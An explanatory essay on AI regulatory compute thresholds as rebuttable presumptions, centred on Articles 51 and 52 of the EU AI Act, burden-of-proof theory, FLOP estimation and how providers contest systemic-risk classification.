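# AI regulatory thresholds as rebuttable presumptions

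## Fixed triggers, rebuttable presumptions and designation

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law places artificial intelligence models under special duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A model that passes it is presumed to fall under these duties, but the company behind the model can contest that presumption. The European Commission can also impose the duties on a model below the threshold. Under other laws, whether the duties apply depends only on whether the model passes the threshold.

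Two models from 2024 show why the choice matters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, well above the EU's threshold, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with about a tenth of that, well below the threshold, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). Much of the saving came from the model's design, which has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but uses only 37 billion of them at any moment. According to *How DeepSeek Did It*, training DeepSeek-V3 took 250 billion operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with 2,448 billion for Llama. DeepSeek-V3 still beat Llama 3.1 405B on key benchmarks, as *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* reported.

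If the law relied only on a numerical threshold, Meta would have regulatory duties for its model, while DeepSeek would have none for a model at least as good. A legislature might accept that result in order to have a rule that leaves no room for dispute. It might instead let Meta show that its model does not belong in the regulated class, let a regulator add DeepSeek's model to that class, or do both.

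### Why regulators count operations

FLOP counts total operations, not operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips running for a week to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Regulators use compute as a proxy because a system's danger, and even its ability, is hard to observe in time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developers and governments often learn what a system can do only after training, or even after deployment, and the EU legislature gave much the same reason in the preamble to the AI Act. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets.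 Heim and Koessler add that compute tracks cost, so a compute threshold spares small firms, and that a company that cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a less capable model. They consider risk estimates and capability tests better guides to danger, but much harder to measure and therefore unsuitable for initial screening.

The drawback of a fixed compute trigger is that it measures risk only indirectly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as an imperfect proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk. Any rule built on a proxy will therefore catch some cases it was not meant for (over-inclusion) and miss some that it was meant for (under-inclusion). Raising the threshold catches fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

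ESM3, a biology model, may be an example of the second kind of error. Its developers used about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) nevertheless argues that the model could help a malicious user with some stages of making a biological weapon, and that the Commission could and should look beyond compute.

Both errors get worse over time. Training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so a fixed line that once covered only a handful of leading models soon covers many more. Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by about the middle of 2025. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens more would probably cross that line within months. Raising the line tenfold would help only briefly, since Epoch AI projects around 30 models above 10^26 by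 the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Meanwhile, the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year, according to estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (2026). Even at the slowest rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later.

Which of these trends should worry a regulator more depends on what the threshold is meant to identify. The AI Act uses it to find models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As the most advanced models improve, older models above the threshold stop meeting that definition, so the threshold covers more models that it shouldn't. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 for roughly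 this reason. A government concerned with one fixed ability, such as competent help with a pathogen, has the opposite problem, because each year models can reach that ability with less training compute and the threshold misses more of them.

Measurement can also leave it unclear whether a model crosses the threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a model that uses 49 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the main training run, just under the EU's threshold. But the AI Act also counts later stages such as fine-tuning, and a little over 3 per cent of extra computation would put the model over the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning takes around 1 per cent of the main run's computation in most cases, and 14 per cent in the largest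 case they knew of. Erben and colleagues cite roughly 20 per cent for an earlier DeepSeek reasoning model. V4-Pro may therefore be on either side. In its strongest mode, it outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor that matches V4-Pro's base version while using at most 16 billion parameters at a time.

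### Four ways to use a number

Under a conclusive trigger, the duties apply to every model that crosses the threshold, whatever else is true of it. Executive Order 14110, which the US president issued in 2023 and his successor revoked, worked this way. A developer whose model passed 10^26 operations had to notify the government and had no procedure for arguing that the model was harmless. Such a trigger offers certainty, but it leaves no way to correct the result when the number of operations is a poor proxy for risk.

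A rebuttable presumption treats one fact as proof of another until the affected party shows otherwise. If a model exceeds a numerical threshold, the regulator may assume it has the capabilities the rule targets unless the company proves that it does not. This presumption determines whether special duties apply to a model. It differs from presumptions in liability law, which concern whether someone has met an existing duty. For example, a court may presume that a defendant was at fault for an injury, or that a manufacturer who followed a recognised technical standard complied with the law.

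An indicative criterion is weaker than either, because it is a number that guides the decision-maker without binding anyone. The EU uses one at a lower level, in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, to help decide whether a model counts as "general-purpose" (able to do a wide range of tasks competently) in the first place. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's working paper had proposed a rebuttable presumption at 10^22 FLOP for models that generate text or images, but the final text raised the number to 10^23 and called it "an indicative criterion". Another law firm, Freshfields, explains that a model that meets the criterion but only transcribes speech or sharpens images is not general-purpose, while a model that misses it may still be. A company that stays silent loses under a presumption, but under an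 indicative criterion the regulator still has to look at what the model can do.

Designation is a regulator's decision that a particular model falls under the duties even though it is below the threshold. The AI Act allows this where a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those the threshold is meant to capture. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, from the Commission's online edition of the Act, presents the power as a complement to the threshold.

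A presumption therefore corrects over-inclusion, and designation corrects under-inclusion. Neither depends on the other, and a legislature can adopt one, both or neither:

| Design | Model above the number | Model below the number |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive trigger alone | Duties apply | No duties |
| Rebuttable presumption alone | Duties apply unless the company rebuts | No duties |
| Conclusive trigger with designation | Duties apply | Duties apply if the regulator designates the model |
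| Rebuttable presumption with designation | Duties apply unless the company rebuts | Duties apply if the regulator designates the model |

The AI Act has the last design. In the opening example, Meta could argue its way out and the Commission could pull DeepSeek in.

Although the table presents the two tools symmetrically, a law that contains both may well correct over-inclusion much more often than under-inclusion. A company covered by mistake knows its own model and has every reason to speak up, so the regulator tends to learn of the mistake from the company. A company that the threshold wrongly leaves out has no such reason, so the regulator must find the model, gather the evidence and write the decision itself.

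A rebuttable presumption lets a company contest only the step that the legislature has chosen to presume. If the law infers capability from compute, a company can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. Showing that a highly capable model is safe will not help it much unless the law also lets it contest the inference from capability to risk.

### What a presumption does to the burden of proof

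In a legal presumption, the basic fact is the one that somebody measures or proves, and the presumed fact is the one that follows from it. In the standard example, once a sender proves that she properly addressed and posted a letter, the court must accept that it arrived unless the other side brings enough evidence that it did not. This obligation distinguishes a presumption from an ordinary inference, which a court may decline to draw. In the AI Act, the basic fact is training compute above 10^25 FLOP, and the presumed fact is that the model has high-impact capabilities.

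How much the opposing party must do depends on which burden the presumption shifts. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence to put a question in issue. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever carries it loses if the matter stays in doubt. The burden of production can be light. Under Idaho Rule of Evidence 301, a party meets it with evidence from which reasonable minds could conclude that the presumed fact does not exist, even if that evidence ultimately fails to persuade. If the party brings less, the court treats the presumed fact as proved.

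American evidence scholars have argued for over a century about which burden a presumption should shift. James Bradley Thayer, in *A Preliminary Treatise on Evidence at the Common Law* (1898), held that it shifts only the burden of production. On his view, as Hawaii's official *Rule 302 Commentary* summarises it, the presumption disappears once the opponent has produced adequate evidence, which is why lawyers call it the "bursting bubble" theory. The party who had to convince the court at the outset still has to. Edmund Morgan thought this gave presumptions far too little force. In "Instructing the Jury upon Presumptions and Burden of Proof" (1933), and again with John Maguire in "Looking Backward and Forward at Evidence" (1937), he argued that the reasons for creating a presumption, such as fairness, policy and probability, also decide who should carry the burden of persuasion, and that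 they still apply after the opponent produces evidence. He therefore held that the opponent must prove that the presumed fact is false.

The committee that drafted *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* of the US Federal Rules of Evidence sided with Morgan and rejected the bursting bubble as too "slight and evanescent", but Congress rewrote the draft. The rule now gives the party facing a presumption the burden of producing evidence and leaves the burden of persuasion where it was. According to the textbook chapter *Federal Rule 301*, courts and commentators read this as essentially Thayer's view. Congress can still write a Morgan presumption into any statute. State rules differ. North Dakota follows Morgan, while the Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 302 Presumptions in civil proceedings* allows both types.

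The dispute matters most when the evidence is mixed. Suppose a company produces benchmark results that put its model behind the leaders, the regulator produces others that put it level with them, and the decision-maker cannot tell who is right. Under Thayer's rule the regulator loses, because the company's evidence has removed the presumption and the regulator must prove its case, whereas under Morgan's rule the company loses because the presumption still requires it to prove that its model is behind.

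How often this happens depends on the standard of proof, which is the level of certainty *s* that the party with the burden must reach. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model has the presumed capabilities. Under Thayer's rule the regulator wins only if *p* is at least *s*, and under Morgan's the company wins only if 1 − *p* is at least *s*. The two rules therefore give different results whenever *p* lies between 1 − *s* and *s*. If *s* is just over one half, they differ only in near-ties, which will be rare. If the law requires 75 per cent certainty, they differ whenever *p* is between 25 and 75 per cent, which covers a large share of the cases that anyone would contest.

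For a compute threshold, Morgan's argument is stronger than Thayer's. Legislators chose the number because regulators cannot easily prove capability and the company holds most of the evidence. Under Thayer's rule, any provider with respectable test results could force the regulator to prove capability in full, which the threshold was meant to avoid. But this argument shows only what a sensible legislature would want. American trial rules do not bind the European Commission, and which burden an EU presumption shifts depends on the law's wording and how EU courts read it.

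A "conclusive presumption" goes further than Morgan's position, because no evidence can overturn it. The name is misleading. If a law says that every model above 10^25 FLOP is conclusively presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and that models with such capabilities carry certain duties, then it simply puts those duties on all models above 10^25 FLOP, whatever their capabilities. The threshold is then a conclusive trigger. The explanatory note of the North Dakota Courts describes conclusive presumptions as "not presumptions at all" but statements of substantive law.

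## How training compute creates a presumption under the EU AI Act

Article 51 of the AI Act connects training compute to the Act's special duties in two steps. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Article 51(1)(a) then classifies a model with such capabilities as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Only the first step is a presumption. The Commission and some legal scholars disagree about whether capabilities are enough to satisfy the second, which is a classification rule.

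The classification matters because it adds to what the Act already requires of every provider, meaning a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties to:

- evaluate the model;
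- assess and mitigate the systemic risks it poses;
- track and report serious incidents; and
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also contain the indicative criterion of 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission says it expects providers to assess risk continuously, from the start of the main training run and for as long as the model is in use. It also treats serious security breaches as reportable incidents, including those in which a model copies out its own parameters. The Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties only if their models are outside the systemic-risk class. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported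 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### From compute to high-impact capabilities

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It doesn't specify any skills or test scores. Read strictly, the definition covers only models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The European Commission reads it a little more loosely, to cover models that are "amongst" the most advanced, and accepts that the required level of capability will rise as the most advanced models improve.

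In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) call this a "moving target problem" because an older model can drop out of the class even though its risks and uses have not changed. They add that if progress stalls and many models reach a similar level, nobody will be able to tell which count as the most advanced.

Training compute is a quick way to find that a model has high-impact capabilities, but the Act also allows other evidence. Article 51(1)(a) refers to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the leaders on benchmarks fits that wording without the presumption, and falling short of 10^25 FLOP does not prove that a model is less capable than the leaders. But the provider of such a model has no clear duty to notify the Commission. The Commission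 reads the Act as currently requiring notification only when a provider crosses 10^25 FLOP or makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. For a strong model below the threshold, the Commission would probably use its separate power of designation.

The threshold has not changed since the Act was passed. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the consolidated text of 27 July in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still sets the threshold at 10^25 and marks no part of the article as new. Article 51(3) provides for the Commission to amend the threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, when technical progress makes this necessary. Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to do so, but it had not committed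 to it. The guidelines have also not changed since July 2025, and the European Commission lists no later version on its website.

### Whether capabilities are enough

Article 3(65) separately defines systemic risk in three parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from a model into the products that other companies build on it.

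The European Commission considers that a model enters the Act's systemic-risk class, and its provider must comply, as soon as the model has high-impact capabilities, whether or not it poses a systemic risk. The introduction to the Commission's guidelines conflates capabilities with risk. It describes models above 10^25 FLOP as presumed to have systemic risk, although Article 51(2) presumes only high-impact capabilities.

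Hacker and colleagues hold that a model counts as systemically risky under the Act only if it has both high-impact capabilities and systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they argue, the Act would treat any leading model as systemically risky, even if near-perfect guardrails kept it from causing systemic harm.

The wording of Article 51(1) supports the Commission's reading. A model "shall be classified" if it meets "any of the following conditions", and condition (a) mentions only capabilities. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that the text seems to point this way at first glance, but they argue from the Act's purpose and structure that systemic risk is a further condition. Training compute supports a presumption only about capabilities, so under their reading somebody would still have to establish a model's impact on the market and its potential to spread after it crossed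 10^25 FLOP, before any of the extra duties applied. Legislators turned to compute because regulators struggle to establish such things in time.

Article 52(2) gives Hacker and colleagues more support. It allows a provider to argue that a model, although it "meets that requirement", exceptionally "does not present, due to its specific characteristics, systemic risks" and so does not belong in the class. If high-impact capabilities alone decided whether a model belonged in the class, a model that actually had them could never benefit from this exception. The Commission accepts that a model with such capabilities will typically present systemic risks but that "there may be cases where this is not so". It does not limit the exception to models whose capabilities lag behind their compute, as it would if it read "that requirement" to mean only the compute threshold.

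Both positions therefore leave room for a highly capable model that poses no systemic risk, and they differ mainly on who has to raise the point. The Commission treats such a model as part of the class until its provider successfully argues for its removal. For Hacker and colleagues, the model was never in the class, and a regulator enforcing Article 55 would presumably have to show the risk first. The Commission's reading fits the Act better, because Article 52(2) treats such a model as an exception and leaves the argument to the provider.

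The two sides disagree most about guardrails. The Commission will not exempt a provider from the class on the basis of safeguards it has built or plans to build. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. Hacker and colleagues could reply that Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and that a good guardrail lowers the probability. That definition appears unchanged in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the Commission has the better argument, because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, and it would be odd if a provider that did this well were then free to stop. A harder case would be a model that poses little risk for some other reason, such as a leading model that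 its provider supplies to a single customer who cannot pass it on.

The phrase "specific to" in Article 3(65) is also ambiguous, and Hacker and colleagues consider three ways to read it. If it means a type of risk that only the most advanced models pose, hardly anything qualifies, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation. If it covers any risk that comes from something the most advanced models can do, such as writing text, many more harms qualify, including hallucinations and large-scale discrimination. They conclude, with some regret, that the law supports a reading in between, on which a risk is systemic if the most advanced models make it significantly greater than less advanced models do. Help with biological weapons would count if new models gave an attacker much more of it than old ones, but a serious harm that old and new models cause to the same extent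 would not.

They propose separating the two ideas in the Act. Systemic risk would have its own definition, and the list of regulated models would rest openly on practical criteria such as compute, benchmark scores or company size. This would describe more accurately what a compute threshold does. It would also weaken the provider's position, because if the duties did not depend on systemic risk, a company could no longer escape them by showing that its model poses none.

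For now, providers have to plan according to the Commission's view because the Commission enforces these rules. However, its guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the rules authoritatively.

### Estimating training compute

Whichever reading is right, everything starts with a number that the provider works out for itself. For large language models of the most common design, the annex to the guidelines gives the usual rule of thumb as a formula:

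C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six arises because running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Take a model with 300 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

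6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the threshold, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes out differently:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

No presumption applies to this second model, although its developer trained it on half as much data again.

The European Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one of its examples, it assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second and that training achieves half of that. At this rate, 10,000 such chips would take about 42 days to perform the 1.8 × 10^25 operations in the first example. Developers must count every operation equally, whatever its numerical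 precision, so using less precise arithmetic does not lower the total.

The Commission offers the formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, and defines P as the total number of parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is not dense, because it uses only a small share of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Putting all 671 billion into the formula gives roughly 4,000 billion operations per token, which is 16 times too many, and would raise the model's estimated training compute from about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to about 6 × 10^25. A provider of such a model should instead count the operations that each pass through the model actually takes, as the annex also allows.

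The main training run accounts for only part of the total. Article 51(2) refers to "cumulative" computation, and the Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even if the developer discards some of the data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The 70-billion-parameter model above would cross the threshold if these other activities added 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or nearly 60 per cent of the compute used in its main run.

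Some of the exclusions are easy to defend, such as those for safety tests and for failed experiments that taught the developer's staff something but added nothing to the model. The exclusion for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is more questionable because the developer need not count the compute used to train the larger model. A company could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model, pass much of its ability to a small one, and report only a fraction of that compute for the small one. The large model would fall under the presumption if the company placed it on the market, but the small one might not, however capable it was.

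The Commission asks for estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. An error of that size would not move either example across the threshold. The first model would still be at 1.26 × 10^25 if its estimate were 30 per cent too high, and the second at 8.2 × 10^24 if its estimate were 30 per cent too low. But an estimate between roughly 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could belong to a model on either side of the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at about 9.7 × 10^24 for its main run, is in that range. Two careful engineers could both follow the guidelines and reach different answers about whether the presumption applies to it.

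### Notifying the Commission

In an ordinary lawsuit, the party relying on a presumption has to prove the basic fact, such as that a letter was posted. Under the AI Act, the provider has to report the basic fact that triggers the presumption against it. Article 52(1) requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay", and at the latest within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that the model will do so.

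The second of these dates is usually the earlier one. Recital 112 in the Act's preamble assumes that developers can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, because they plan large training runs and reserve the chips in advance. The European Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run even begins. Suppose a company decides on 1 March to train the 300-billion-parameter model described above, starting in May. It should notify the Commission by 15 March, when there is no model to test yet. The company may submit an argument with the notification that the model does not belong in the class, but that argument will rest on forecasts.

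It is less clear how sure a developer must be that its model will meet the threshold. The Commission refers to cases where a provider can "reasonably foresee" that its model is "reasonably likely" to do so, which leaves much to judgement while plans are still changing. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, address what should count as reasonable certainty that a model will exceed the threshold. The answer matters to a company that estimates, say, 9 × 10^24 FLOP but has not yet set its fine-tuning budget.

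A provider whose compute estimate falls below 10^25 does not have to notify the Commission, but the Commission expects it to track its compute during and after training. The Commission treats all later development by the same provider, before and after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider that keeps training a released model may therefore cross the threshold long after launch, and the two-week notification period would run from when it knew it would cross.

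The notification can be short. It must give the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. The second significant figure is more precise than a 30 per cent margin of error warrants. The description of the method is more useful because it lets the Commission check what the provider has counted.

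The duty to notify the Commission has applied since 2 August 2025. If a company was already training a model above the threshold on that date, or planning to, and meant to place it on the EU market afterwards, the Commission expected it to give notice within two weeks. Providers of models already on the market, such as Meta with Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider.

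### The softer criterion at 10^23 FLOP

Article 51(2) applies only to general-purpose AI models, so a provider must first decide whether its model is one. The Act's definition requires a model to display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of tasks, but it sets no numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is likely to be general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

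The 10^23 FLOP figure derives from recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission looked at eight models of about that size, which had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and chose a typical value. It had first proposed a lower figure, based partly on small models from universities and research non-profits, but then decided that these did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover. The 10^23 figure still covers many more models than 10^25 does. In July 2025, according to the technology news site The Stack, Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, compared with 33 above 10^25 at about the same time.

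A model can be general-purpose even if it falls below the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and a model above the threshold may not be. In the Commission's example, a speech-transcription model generates text and took 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the threshold, but it is not general-purpose if transcribing speech is the only task it does competently. The Commission expects both kinds of exception to be rare.

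Unlike the presumption at 10^25, this criterion puts no burden of proof on anyone. The company that makes the transcription model can conclude that it is not general-purpose without notifying the Commission or waiting for a decision.

The Commission chose compute at this level partly because it lacked a better measure. While it was drafting the guidelines, its AI Office considered benchmarks "too immature" to classify general-purpose models reliably, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. That view is in tension with Article 51(1)(a), which relies on benchmarks and similar tools to identify high-impact capabilities.

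The softer criterion can also decide whether the stronger one applies. If the transcription model had taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, it would be at twice the systemic-risk threshold, but it would still not be a general-purpose model, so Article 51(2) would not cover it and its provider would have no presumption to rebut. However, the provider makes this judgement alone. If the Commission later finds that the model can do much more than transcribe speech, the notification deadline will have passed and the provider may face a fine.

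## How a provider contests the presumption

A provider that wants to keep its model out of the systemic-risk class must argue for this when it notifies the European Commission of the model. Article 52(2) of the AI Act allows it to include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments. Until it decides, the provider must comply with the duties for systemic-risk models.

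Suppose a mid-sized company decides on 1 October 2026 to train a language model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold, and plans to start training on 1 December. It expects the model to be useful but well behind the most capable models. It has to notify the Commission by 15 October, so it has two weeks to prepare its arguments and must do so before it has a model to test.

### The capability argument and the risk argument

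The company can argue that its model will lack high-impact capabilities, or that the model will have them but still pose no systemic risk. The Commission allows both arguments, although the wording of the Act fits only the second. The European Commission's *Article 52* opens the procedure to a provider whose model "meets the condition" in Article 51(1)(a), which is having high-impact capabilities. A company that denies its model has these capabilities is arguing that the model does not meet the condition.

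In its guidelines, the European Commission avoids this problem through the definition of systemic risk, which is "specific to" high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot pose one. Recital 112 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports this reading. It presumes that a model over the threshold poses systemic risk, so a company can rebut the presumption by disproving either the capabilities or the risk. The Commission is surely right to allow the capability argument, because the presumption would not be rebuttable if a company could contest it only by conceding the presumed fact.

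To make the capability argument, a company has to show that its model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models, but not that the model is harmless. The company in the example would use this argument.

The risk argument is much harder to make. The European Commission's guidelines give no example of a model that would succeed with it and do not list the evidence a provider should send. They rule out existing or planned safety measures as a ground. In its online answers to common questions, the Commission explains that a provider may still contest the classification if its model poses no systemic risk "even without implemented safety and security measures".

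A provider therefore has to consider its model as if every safeguard were removed. This test makes sense because users can sometimes get around a model's refusals with prompts, and anyone who has the parameters of an open model can train the refusals away. The provider can still use its safeguards to meet its duty to mitigate risk under Article 55.

In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission lists large-scale harms that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. To rebut the presumption, a provider would have to show that its model poses none of these risks on a large scale even without safeguards, which few providers of leading models could do.

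It is also unclear what counts as a safety measure. A developer might remove virology papers from the training data so that the model never learns to help with a pathogen. That looks more like a characteristic of the model than a safeguard added to it, and the Commission asks about data selection when it assesses capabilities. But the model could still match leading models at everything else, including hacking, so the developer would have addressed only one of the risks. Similarly, a provider that supplies a leading model to a few vetted customers could argue that the model has too little reach to affect the Union market, but the Commission could reply that restricting access is itself a mitigation.

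### What the company files

Providers send their documents through EU SEND, a secure platform, and the European Commission lists notifications under Article 52(2) among the things to submit there. For the capability argument, it expects whatever the provider knows at that point about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. It also "strongly" advises providers to send any other information that bears on capability, such as:

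- the model's architecture and number of parameters;
- the number of training examples, and how the provider selected and processed the data;
- the training techniques;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images;
- the tools the provider expects it to use; and
- the expected context length, meaning how much material the model can take in at once.

These details let the Commission check a forecast. A model that can search the web and run code will often do better than the same model without those tools, so a provider that reports only scores obtained without tools may understate the capabilities of the model it is about to release. A new architecture may also make a model more capable for the same amount of compute.

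The company in the example has to rely on forecasts. The usual method is a scaling analysis, in which a developer trains several small models, plots their scores against their training compute, and extends the line to the size of the planned model. Say that three trial models score as follows on a set of tests with a maximum of 100 points:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10^22 | 10 |
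| 2 × 10^23 | 22 |
| 2 × 10^24 | 34 |
| 2 × 10^25 (planned model) | 46 (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, so the company forecasts a score of 46. It allows up to 15 more points for fine-tuning and tools, which gives a range of 46 to 61. Real scores do not always rise this evenly, and a forecast across several orders of magnitude deserves less trust than one across a single order of magnitude.

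The provider has to choose the tests itself. Article 51 provides for the Commission to specify benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, but the Commission had adopted none when it wrote the guidelines, and it does not seem to have treated the subject as urgent since. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal Commission document put the criteria for designating systemic-risk models among the rules the Commission would de-prioritise in 2026. The Commission had advice to draw on from a pool of outside experts, which its Joint Research Centre ran until June 2025 to develop methods for determining when models might pose systemic risks (JRC, 2025). Without an official set of tests, a provider can pick those on which its model looks weakest, and the Commission can respond with others.

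Under a strict reading of Article 52(2), the company would also have to rely on its forecast, because a provider must submit its arguments "with its notification". However, the European Commission says it "may" take account of information that a provider sends later, citing the provider's right to good administration. The company could therefore send real test results in January, once it has a model, though the Commission has not promised to wait for them.

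A company that modifies somebody else's model heavily enough to become the provider of the modified version can contest the presumption in the same way. The Commission's usual criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, and the original is in the systemic-risk class, the criterion is instead a third of the threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Because the original already had high-impact capabilities, the company would have to explain why its own version does not.

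### How the Commission decides

Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject a provider's arguments if they "are not sufficiently substantiated" and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that the model poses no systemic risk. The word "demonstrate" suggests that the provider carries the burden of persuasion.

The European Commission uses different language for the capability argument. It places on the provider "the burden of adducing evidence", which sounds like a burden of production, and says it will assess whether the provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The second phrase comes from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, and does not appear in Article 52. EU courts have already had to decide how strong arguments must be to meet the "manifestly" standard under that Act.

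The guidelines' standard seems lower than the Act's, because a company can call a presumption into question without disproving it. The word "manifestly" narrows the difference, since an arguable doubt will not be enough. A company whose test results conflict will fail under either standard.

The difference matters when a provider can raise strong doubt but cannot offer complete proof, which will be true of most contests before training. A provider can't demonstrate much about a model that does not exist yet, but a good forecast can still make it obvious that the presumption probably does not fit. The Commission's wording therefore gives early contests a realistic chance of success, which they might lose if a court required providers to "demonstrate" their case.

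The Act also does not specify what happens if a provider submits solid evidence that still falls short of demonstrating the absence of risk. It requires the Commission to reject the arguments if they are poorly substantiated and the provider has failed to demonstrate that absence. The Commission could conclude that it may accept arguments that are well substantiated but not conclusive, or it could say that a provider that has not demonstrated the absence of risk has not met Article 52(2) in the first place.

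Under Thayer's theory of presumptions, if a company raised enough doubt, the regulator would have to prove the model's capabilities with its own evidence. The guidelines contain no such stage. The model leaves the class if the Commission accepts the company's arguments and stays in it otherwise.

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must hear the provider. It sends a draft of the decision, and the provider can respond and ask to see the file. The final decision must give reasons, whether or not it favours the provider. These rights come from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Commission's own rules of procedure.

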